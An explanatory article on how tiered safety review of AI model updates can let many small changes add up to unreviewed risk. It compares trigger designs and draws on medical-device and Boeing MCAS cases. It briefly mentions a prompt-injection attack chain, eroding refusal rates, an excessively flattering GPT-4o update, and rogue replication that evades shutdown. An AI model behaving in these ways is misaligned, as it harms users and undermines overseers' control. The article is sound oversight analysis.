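# Cumulative risk from small AI model updates that each avoid full safety review

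## How tiered review of AI models works

Tiered review is a way of deciding how much safety testing each new version of an AI model needs. A developer reserves its complete assessment for versions that look like a large advance, and runs a shorter set of tests on the smaller updates in between. Several of the largest AI companies have published safety frameworks that work this way, and a European Union code of practice makes the same division. The main objection is that many small updates can add up to a large advance, even though none is big enough on its own to trigger the complete assessment. The strength of this objection depends on the details of the rules, above all on which earlier version the developer compares the new one with.

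### How a model changes after release

A developer first pre-trains an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude on enormous amounts of text and images, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. After some further training, the developer freezes the weights, evaluates the model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Today's large models do not learn from their conversations with users, so they stay the same, and the test results hold, until the developer issues an update.

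Some updates change a model's weights through post-training, which is any training after the large initial run, called pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers continue post-training after release because it avoids a new pre-training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, continual fine-tuning lets capabilities "accumulate across successive training rounds".

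Other updates change how a model is run or who can use it, without changing its weights. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that can only write a program in one go becomes much more useful once scaffolding lets it run the program, read the error message and try again. The developer can also allow more computation per answer, so that the model works on a problem for longer before replying. Other options are to connect new tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, and to widen access from the developer's own staff to paying customers to the general public.

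Changes made after pre-training can improve a model's capabilities substantially. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed a range of these enhancements and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of them raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures are old, and the paper reports no new experiments. But the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew on a similar finding to suggest that policy may need to anticipate such gains, and the 2026 edition attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to computation at the time of use. A rule that requires review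 only for new pre-training runs would miss much of that progress.

### Full review, light checks and triggers

A full review is the complete safety assessment that a scheme requires before a major release. It includes in-depth evaluations, a decision on safeguards and often outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces one example, the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on the most advanced models. Under the Code, a company identifies the dangers a model might pose, analyses each through tests and modelling, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safety measures, because a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what it could do. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate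 for most of these evaluations.

A light check is a shorter, often automated set of tests for updates that the developer judges minor. Staff might run a few sets of benchmark questions and compare the scores with earlier ones. The trigger is the condition that sends a model to full review. An incremental update is a change to the model, or to the system around it, that does not meet the trigger when judged alone, and most of the dispute is about judging updates this way.

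Schemes sort updates into tiers mainly because full review is slow and developers release often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, gives this reason: "More frequent deployments require scalable evaluations." The Code bases its tiers on proportionality, meaning that scrutiny should match the risk and a company need not repeat earlier assessments that still fit the model. For example, a correction to the way a chatbot formats tables does not need a month of work by biosecurity experts. OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, that its stricter requirements slow its releases. These requirements include a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release.

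### Four kinds of trigger

To decide whether an update is small enough to avoid full review, a developer compares it with an earlier version of the model, called the reference version. Two review schemes with the same tests and the same numerical limit can give very different results if they use different reference versions.

Under a previous-version trigger, staff compare each update with the one just before it (version 9 with version 8, for example), so the reference version moves forward with every release. A rule about "material" or "significant" improvement works this way whenever staff measure improvement from the latest release. Google DeepMind, for example, requires a further risk assessment after a "material increase in performance". As quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, this rule doesn't specify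 the reference version.

An aggregate-change trigger compares each new version with the last one that had a full review. It requires another full review once the total change passes a limit, however many releases came in between. Anthropic used a rule of this kind in version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, and set the limit at a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a developer that doubles both its computation and the efficiency of its algorithms increases its effective compute fourfold.

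A capability threshold is a fixed level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, so checking a model against it requires no reference version. A scheme can order a full review when a model reaches or nears the threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two such levels: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open new ones. These levels may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the framework after one of its models neared the Critical level in cybersecurity. Threshold schemes usually add a safety margin, the distance kept between a model's measured ability and the threshold, to cover measurement error and later improvement. The margin matters because a test measures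 a model with the scaffolding available at the time. In a passage that METR quotes, OpenAI regards any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

Finally, a calendar trigger requires full review after a set time, whatever the light checks have found. If the reviewed version becomes the new reference version, this is periodic re-baselining. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter. Microsoft does a preliminary assessment of its models at least every six months, and a deeper one only if the results warrant it. Unlike the other triggers, a calendar trigger doesn't depend on anyone measuring a change correctly.

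Real frameworks mix these types. Naver evaluates its models every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, and Anthropic's old rule set both a limit on effective compute and a six-month limit on accumulated fine-tuning.

### The objection, stated exactly

Let x(k) be the measured capability of the k-th version of a model, x(0) the capability of the last version that went through full review, and t the size of the trigger. Under a previous-version trigger, version k escapes full review whenever

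x(k) − x(k−1) < t.

Suppose this holds for every update from 1 to n. The total change is the sum of the steps:

x(n) − x(0) = [x(1) − x(0)] + [x(2) − x(1)] + … + [x(n) − x(n−1)].

Each bracket is smaller than t, so the total is smaller than n × t. The rule sets no other limit on the total, and this one rises with every release. The total can therefore be far above t even though no single step reached it. A developer can get there without intending to avoid review, simply by releasing often. Environmental lawyers have long dealt with the same problem under the name "cumulative effects", meaning the combined effect of an action and other past, present and foreseeable actions.

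A hypothetical example shows how the triggers differ. A model scores 40 on a 100-point test of dangerous ability and passes a full review. The developer then releases one update a month for a year, each adding 3 points, so the model ends at 76. The trigger is a 10-point increase. Whenever a review is due, the developer completes it before releasing the new version.

| Trigger | Updates that get full review | Furthest any released version gets from the last fully reviewed one |
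|---|---|---|
| Previous version, 10 points | None | 36 points |
| Aggregate change, 10 points | 4, 8 and 12 | 9 points |
| Capability threshold at 70 | 10 | 27 points |
| Capability threshold at 80 | None | 36 points |
| Calendar, every six months | 6 and 12 | 15 points |

With the previous-version trigger, the developer measures each of the twelve updates against the version before it, finds a 3-point increase that is below the 10-point threshold, and never orders a full review. If it had released the same improvements together, the 36-point increase would have triggered a full review immediately, even though users would have ended up with the same model.

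The aggregate-change trigger removes that oddity. By the fourth update, the model is 12 points above the reference version, which exceeds the limit, and the count restarts from there. No version can reach users without a full review if it measures 10 or more points above the last fully reviewed version. This protection depends on the test, because improvements it does not detect do not count towards the limit.

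Whether and when the capability threshold triggers a full review depends almost entirely on where it is set. If it is set at 70, the tenth update reaches it exactly, and a safety margin of 5 points would move the review up to the ninth update, at 67. If it is set at 80, the model gains 36 points in a year without ever getting a full review. Someone who trusts the threshold may find nothing wrong with that, because on this view gains matter little unless they cross it. They also have to trust the test, the margin and the assumption that nothing important happens below the threshold.

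The calendar trigger limits the time between reviews, but the amount of change still depends on the pace of development. With monthly updates, the version in use just before each review is 15 points from the last reviewed one. If the developer releases two such updates a month, the gap grows to 33 points under the same rule.

### What can build up besides capability

In the toy case x stood for capability, but safeguards and exposure can also shift a little with each update.

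A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its skills, so later training for another purpose can weaken it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post describes how this might happen in a coding assistant. Users push back when it refuses, most of them for legitimate reasons, and a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less. The post is about models that would learn continuously from live use, which its author considers some way off for frontier systems, but a developer that fine-tunes on user feedback in separate rounds could plausibly get the same result more slowly. If a light check allows the refusal rate to fall by one percentage point per update, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests could refuse only 86% after twelve updates, and so answer 14% of them instead of 2%. Drug-trial statisticians call this pattern bio-creep,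 a gradual decline through a chain of approvals that each show only that the new version is not much worse than the last. One remedy in the post, called drift bounds, would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation beyond that. This is in effect an aggregate-change trigger, and it can cover behaviour as well as skill.

Exposure can grow without any change to a model's weights. A company might release a model to ten thousand testers as a chat assistant, then open it to everyone, then connect it to users' email and later let it make payments. A test that measures only the model's own ability would show no change at any of these steps. The Code therefore has separate lists for a model's capabilities, its propensities (the ways it tends to behave) and other risk sources, including access to tools, the number of users and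 the level of human oversight.

Capability is therefore different from risk, which under the Code depends on the probability and severity of harm. A model that can find flaws in banking software poses little danger in a sealed laboratory, more when a million people can use it, and more again if its refusals have weakened. In OpenAI's November post, the test for moving a model to the next stage is whether the combined protections are sufficient for both the model's capabilities and the access people have to it. The 36 points in the toy case measure how far the model has moved since its last full review, not how much more harm it is likely to do. A developer that strengthened its safeguards along the way could end the year with a safer product than it began with.

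## The case that small updates add up to unreviewed risk

If developers compare each update only with the previous version to decide whether it needs full review, a year of small updates can make a model more or less dangerous without any full review to determine which. The objection to tiered review is that a series of reasonable decisions can produce a result that nobody examined and that people might have refused if asked to approve all the changes at once.

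The economist Alfred Kahn named the general problem in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. Revenue fell, and in May 1959 the railway ended the service, to the dismay of its commuters. Each traveller had chosen only how to make one journey, but together those choices led to the end of the service, and nobody had asked the travellers whether Ithaca should have a railway. In Kahn's notation, if a hundred consumers choose x and the market therefore delivers X, where X equals 100x, the same people wouldn't necessarily have voted for X.

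Unlike Kahn's travellers, who were strangers and couldn't see the total effect of their decisions, an AI developer makes all its own updates and can compare its latest model with last year's at any time. That should make the AI problem easier to solve. But the people of Ithaca noticed when the trains stopped, and no comparable event reveals a gradual rise in a model's ability to help with something like a cyberattack.

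### Steps that sum

The earlier example of twelve 3-point updates assumed perfect measurement, but real tests are noisy. This further weakens comparisons between neighbouring versions, whose differences are the hardest to detect.

Suppose the light check is a set of 200 questions and the model gets about half of them right. Each score then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5. By the usual statistical convention, staff would need to see a gap of about 10 points to call it significant. If each monthly update adds a true gain of 3 points, the measured change will usually fall below that threshold, and staff can honestly report "no significant change" month after month. If they instead compare the twelfth update with the model that passed full review, the noise is about the same but the gain is 36 points, more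 than seven times the standard error. A larger test or a question-by-question comparison would reduce the noise in both cases, but the change would still be much easier to see against the older version.

### Changes that are harmless alone

Adding up the risks of individual updates understates the total risk when the updates interact. A developer might give a model web browsing in March, long-term memory in May and the ability to make payments in July. Staff might check browsing for harmful content, memory for leaks of private data and payments for errors, and find little wrong. But the three features together allow an attack that none allows alone, in which a malicious web page plants an instruction that the model stores and acts on weeks later by sending someone money.

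If one change alone adds risk a and another alone adds risk b, together they add a + b + c, where c is the interaction. In principle a previous-version trigger can catch c, because testing the whole system after the later change measures b + c. But staff miss c when they choose tests to suit the update, which is a large part of how a light check saves work. Twenty updates need twenty such tests, but they contain 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Nobody can test every combination, and most don't matter. A full review avoids this problem by starting from the finished system and the harms it could cause, rather than from a list of changes. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew, may be a mild example. The company suspected that several changes that had looked good separately made the model excessively flattering in combination.

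Capability, safeguards and exposure also interact. As a rough model, expected harm is the number of harmful requests, times the share that the model answers, times the chance that an answer is good enough to use. If each factor rises by half over a year, expected harm rises to about 3.4 times its old level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Three teams that each track one factor would each see a 50% increase.

### Errors that multiply

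Even a good light check will sometimes pass an update that should have gone to full review. Let p be the chance of this happening at any one update, and k the number of updates. The chance of getting through all of them without a miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A check that seems reliable for a single update is much less reliable over a long series. If each update has an independent 2% chance of introducing a problem that the check misses, the chance of at least one missed problem is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, after 20 updates and about 64% after 50.

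The 33% figure takes p as the chance of a miss per update, which is lower than the check's failure rate on dangerous updates if most updates are harmless. If only one update in ten deserves full review and the check misses 2% of those, p is 0.2% and the figure for 20 updates falls to about 4%. The formula also assumes that misses are independent, but a developer that reuses the same questions will tend to miss the same things. Without that assumption, and with p at 2%, the chance of at least one miss could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. At the low end, the check is either right every time or wrong every time, so a single miss means that all twenty updates get through.

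The effect of a missed change depends on which version later updates are compared with. Under a previous-version trigger, the version that wrongly passed becomes the standard for the next comparison, and the error is permanent. An aggregate-change trigger keeps the old reference in place, so each later update gives staff another chance to notice the change.

### A simulation of approval rules

Biostatisticians have studied these problems in medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update machine-learning products under a procedure agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several such procedures in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

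The software classifies patients as having a condition or not. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. One real product, which looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. An update counts as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a margin of 5 percentage points and at least one of them rises. The margin is useful because it lets a manufacturer accept slightly more false alarms in return for catching many more strokes.

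Under this definition, a series of acceptable updates can produce a worse product. Suppose version A has sensitivity and specificity both at 0.80, version B has 0.77 and 0.82, and version C has 0.79 and 0.79. B is acceptable compared with A, and C is acceptable compared with B, but C is worse than A on both measures. This decline, called bio-creep, can happen even when every measurement is accurate. In practice, staff have to estimate both measures from a limited number of patients, and errors in those estimates make bio-creep worse.

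Feng and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the reference version. Reset tests each update against the last approved version, as a previous-version trigger does. Baseline always tests against the first version. Two more elaborate rules require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and also set an error budget. Each statistical test has some chance of passing a bad update, and under these rules the chances may add up to no more than 0.2 over a window of 15 time points. Spread evenly, that is a little over 1% per test, compared with 5% under Reset and Baseline. The manufacturer recovers the budget as old tests leave the window. Under one of the two rules, it also recovers some when an update proves clearly better than earlier versions.

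In the deterioration simulation, the manufacturer repeatedly proposes updates that make one measure 0.025 worse and the other 0.0125 better, alternating which one gets worse. Every proposal is within the margin, but performance trends downwards. The simulation covers 200 time points, and the table gives averages over 50 runs. In the other simulation shown, proposals improve for 15 time points, then switch between declining and recovering every ten time points until time point 100.

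| Rule | Reference version | Final specificity, steady deterioration | Final specificity, improvement then decline and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, as no updates are allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Reset | Last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | First version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Error budget | All approved versions | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Error budget with rewards | All approved versions | 0.782 | 0.799 |

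Under steady deterioration, Reset lost almost 7 points of specificity, more than the margin allows in any single step. Among 1,000 healthy patients, false alarms would rise from 213 to 281. Sensitivity also fell, from 0.788 to 0.715. The statistical test rejected most of the 200 proposed updates, so these declines came from only about nine approved ones. Baseline held specificity at 0.778, and the error budgets did slightly better. Feng and colleagues designed the simulation to provoke bio-creep, so it shows that Reset can fail badly but not how often a real manufacturer would behave this way.

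Baseline failed in the other simulation. The first version was poor, with a specificity of about 0.70, and later versions reached about 0.80. Because Baseline compared each update with the first version, a model could lose most of those gains and still look acceptable. The manufacturer got more than 40 updates through, many of them bad, and finished with a specificity of 0.749. Reset finished at 0.801 because its reference version had improved along with the product. A fixed reference version is therefore not a safeguard either, and it should be updated only after a check strong enough to justify the change.

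The error budgets ranked near the top in both simulations, but they delayed good updates along with bad ones. When Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer making large, genuine improvements, specificity averaged over the whole run was about 0.755 under the error budgets, 0.770 under Reset and 0.790 when every update was approved immediately. The budgets also cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing approvals, so Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts might do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the automatic procedure to handle updates in between.

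All of these guarantees depend on the patients staying much the same. When the simulated population changed so that a bad update could look good for a while, the error-budget rule performed poorly. Feng (2020) addressed this weakness in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* and found that no fixed approval strategy did best in all four simulated settings. Repeated tests against a baseline worked well with stable data but badly when conditions shifted just after each approval. Feng's alternative becomes stricter or looser as results come in, and it lets the software decline to make a prediction, for a known penalty, when no version looks trustworthy. That option keeps the average error within a limit. Refusing all updates also carries a risk, because in hospital records covering ten years of intensive care, a model that was never updated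 gradually got worse at predicting deaths.

These findings carry over only partly to general AI models. The studies concern falling accuracy, which the manufacturer can measure because doctors eventually establish who was ill. The objection to tiered AI review is mostly about rising capability, and nobody can safely wait for a real attack to learn whether a model has become able to assist one. The closest match to accuracy is the refusal rate, which a developer can measure and which can fall gradually, just as specificity does under Reset.

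For capability, a permanently fixed reference version would err in the opposite direction from Baseline. Once a model had gained more than the trigger allows, every later update would require full review, even a trivial one, which would be wasteful but not dangerous. For refusals, the danger is the same as in the simulation. A developer that had raised its refusal rate from 85% to 98% could let it fall back to 85% and still match the version it first reviewed.

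### The ancestry of a hip implant

Some US medical devices have reached the market through chains of small changes that each avoided full review. Under a process called 510(k), a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, known as its predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. The stricter route, premarket approval, requires clinical data and corresponds to full review. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how small differences can grow over repeated clearances until a device bears little resemblance to the last ancestor with scientific evidence behind it.

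The best-known example is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA records to trace the implant's predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing it unusually often. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales put its five-year rate of repeat surgery at about 13%, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010.

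DePuy also justified the design by citing separate predicates for separate features, including the metal-on-metal joint and the size of the ball. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that each feature resembled something the FDA had already cleared, but no earlier device had combined them. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg call this a "split predicate". A reviewer could accept every comparison without knowing how the features would work together in a patient.

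A comparison with the last full review was impossible in this case because there had never been one. The ancestry led back to three metal-on-metal hips in use before 1976, when the US introduced its system of device review. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because the implants needed replacing far more often than other designs. Anyone who had asked when a regulator last examined this line of devices in full would have had reason to demand a trial. According to RAPS, the researchers thought a trial might have revealed the problem, since the high rate of repeat surgery was visible in the Australian data after nine months.

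Both accumulation and regulatory delay were causes. Metal-on-metal hips belonged to the highest risk class, which Congress had meant to go through premarket approval. The FDA had not finished moving them to that process by the end of 2012, so a temporary exemption lasted for decades. FDA guidance tells manufacturers to add up their own changes since a device's last clearance. Doing so would not have fixed this chain, because each clearance was only a comparison and moved the reference version forward without the evidence a full review would have supplied.

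Long chains are common, and most don't end in a recall. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* reports that 77 meshes the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 had a median of 33 ancestors each, spread over about seven generations. Lefkovich and Rothenberg say that laboratory and other non-clinical tests usually control the risk from small changes. Their own case, the da Vinci Si surgical robot, had 50 distinct devices in its family tree, from ordinary surgical instruments to freezing probes. They see it as an example of a manufacturer making a large technical jump by combining well-understood parts. The hip shows that such a jump can go badly wrong, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

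### How MCAS grew

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it by amending the existing certificate. Its new, larger engines changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. Bad sensor data triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

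*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs the history of MCAS from Boeing's records. In June 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a function the 737 already had. The description was technically accurate, but it made a new system sound like an incremental update.

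On the morning of 30 March 2016, while MCAS was still in development, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let it act at lower speeds, where a stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official didn't know about the redesign and agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

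Boeing already had records of several other weaknesses. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague thought it wasn't. Each weakness made the others more serious. A pilot might cope with one mistaken activation, but on the first flight to crash, false data from one sensor activated the system more than 20 times, and the crew's manual didn't mention MCAS.

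An international panel of aviation authorities, which the FAA convened after the second crash, reached a similar view. Reuters quoted its finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that Boeing staff who did certification work had been under undue pressure. In a later review, the FAA (2022) listed the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as a safety issue separate from the single sensor and the repeated commands.

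Comparing the final MCAS with the version FAA staff had last considered would have been more useful than comparing the finished aircraft with the original 737 of 1967, which differed from it in half a century of other changes. The final MCAS worked over a wider range of speeds and could move the stabiliser further, but it still depended on one sensor. That should have been enough to reopen the safety assessment. A new assessment might not have prevented the crashes, because reviewers might still have accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds.

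The MCAS case is weaker evidence for pure accumulation than the simulation or the hip case. The decisive changes were few, and Boeing had a commercial reason to make them sound small, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no simulator training. The case is still relevant to the question of who classifies updates. Under most tiered schemes for AI, the developer decides whether an update is minor, and deciding that it isn't can delay the release by weeks. An aggregate-change rule would have helped the FAA only if someone had told the agency about the redesign of 30 March.

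## The case for reviewing small updates lightly

Developers who review small updates lightly can accept that small changes add up. They argue that other parts of the system deal with their combined effect, and that fully reviewing every update would itself cause harm. Some of these arguments are good reasons to release often but weaker reasons to compare each update only with the previous version.

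### Learning from each release

OpenAI releases AI systems in stages, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next system, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It says that if transformative AI will instead arrive in one sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI took this more cautious approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first kept back for fear of misuse.

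Small updates also make mistakes easier to trace and undo. If a model's behaviour gets worse after an update with two changes, staff have only those two to check and can go back to last month's version. After releasing a year's work at once, they may have to check dozens of changes, with no recent version to return to.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that is pessimistic about advanced AI, questions what OpenAI means by "continuous". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters usually use the word for progress that follows the trend in past data. That trend can be steep, so continuous progress does not guarantee enough time between releases to learn anything. Live use also reveals some problems better than others. Users complain about common faults, such as flattery or wrong answers, but a group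 that has found a way to use a model in an attack will not report it.

Another criticism concerns the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the post inclines the company to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Gradual change is unlikely to produce such evidence, because each version looks much like the last.

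OpenAI itself qualifies this argument. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it expects that it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had already said that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. A later post on OpenAI's website called for "extreme caution" and said that the company would hold back further scaling as needed.

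Even without those limits, iterative deployment is an argument for small releases but doesn't settle how to review them. A developer can release a model every month, learn from each release, and still compare the latest version with the last one that had a full review. What it learns from users should improve that review.

### The cost of reviewing everything

Between October 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI followed GPT-5 with eight releases that each set a new capability record. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives 20 business days as a minimum for most evaluations. At that rate, reviewing the eight releases one after another would have taken 160 business days, but those seven months contain only 152 weekdays, including holidays. OpenAI would have had no time left to review the minor updates in between.

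Full reviews delay repairs as well as new features. Suppose users discover a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, and the developer has a fix two days later. If the fix needs a review of 20 working days, the vulnerable version stays in use for another four weeks. Developers might also leave small faults alone because fixing them would take a month.

Frequent reviews can also be less thorough. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), adopted in 2023, required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late because staff were improving their methods. Even so, some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the change,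 quotes the company's explanation that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The commentator accepted six months for the time being, but expected to be less comfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous.

Outside evaluators already work under time pressure. METR had two weeks to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI built for programming. Eight days after METR got access, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the version being tested and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. If the same staff had to assess many more updates, each assessment would probably be even shorter.

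The 160-day figure overestimates what the Code would require, because different teams can work at the same time and the Code lets a company reuse earlier assessments that still fit the model. Reviewing the accumulated change also takes much less time than reviewing every update. If OpenAI had fully reviewed every fourth of those eight releases, it would have needed two reviews, or 40 business days. A rule could also let companies release urgent fixes immediately and examine them in the next full review. The time required is therefore a strong argument against fully reviewing every update, but a much weaker one against fully reviewing accumulated change.

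### Thresholds that stay in place

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to test routinely whether its models' abilities fell "sufficiently far below" the thresholds for stronger safeguards. A preliminary assessment would decide whether a model needed the comprehensive one. Defenders of this approach argue that a fixed threshold makes the size of each step irrelevant. If the threshold is T, staff check whether

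x(k) ≥ T,

where x(k) is the capability of version k. No earlier version appears in the condition, so a model that arrives at T in twelve small steps meets the same test as one that arrives in a single jump. As long as staff measure every version correctly, they will catch the first one to reach T.

The weakness is that staff don't know x(k) and have only a measurement of it. If the test understates a model's ability by 10 points, the model will appear to reach a threshold of 80 only when its true level is 90. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the published frameworks of five AI companies and found this kind of error in several. They argue that companies treat evaluation results as the maximum a model can do, when the results show only a minimum. They also argue that none of the five frameworks adequately allows for false negatives,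 meaning tests that miss a dangerous ability.

In the same review, Collman and colleagues question how often companies test. OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework, since replaced, to run evaluations often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Collman and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often that requires testing, and that a 1.5-fold increase might be enough to cross a threshold. The problem is worse for small updates, because "measuring every version" usually means giving most versions only the light check.

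Anthropic's own experience supports part of this criticism. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic had therefore decided not to rely on the threshold alone, and had promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. This rule adds a form of aggregate-change trigger, because it compares each new model with Opus 4.5 and so counts several small gains together.

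A threshold also protects only against dangers a company has chosen to measure. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its March 2025 commitments because it thought the ability was not yet understood well enough. A model could become more persuasive with every update without approaching any threshold in the policy.

### A margin that lasts until the next review

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, as Collman and colleagues quote it, includes an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of evaluations. In the simplest case, a safety margin should be at least

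(expected gain per month × months until the next review) + measurement error.

If a model gains 3 points a month, reviews are six months apart, and the test may be wrong by 5 points, the developer needs a margin of 3 × 6 + 5 = 23 points. With a danger level of 80, the developer should act when the model scores 57. Choosing the margin requires a forecast of the rate of progress, because if it rises to 6 points a month, the 18 points set aside for improvement last only three months.

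Anthropic's first policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a model that passed the tests should remain below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company planned to test again after each fourfold increase, so the buffer should have covered the gap between tests with room to spare. But designing such a test requires predicting how much an ability will improve with six times the compute. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had used observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

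Some improvements also use up the buffer without any new pre-training. Some of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a single one might exhaust a sixfold buffer on some tasks. A developer would notice only if its measure of effective compute included such gains.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the organisation's 2025 assessment of GPT-5 as a step towards assessing "near-future models" as well as the new one. METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to lead to either of two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire resources, operate independently of humans and evade shutdown. METR defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to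 GPT-5, without any meaningful change in architecture or in the model's access to tools and resources that affected the risk.

When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived, METR checked whether it fell within this range. METR's main measure was the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The new model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The increase was in line with past progress, and METR found no changes in the model's design or access that mattered for these risks, so it classed the model as a low-risk incremental improvement. The full assessment of GPT-5 had in effect covered a range of later models in advance, including this one.

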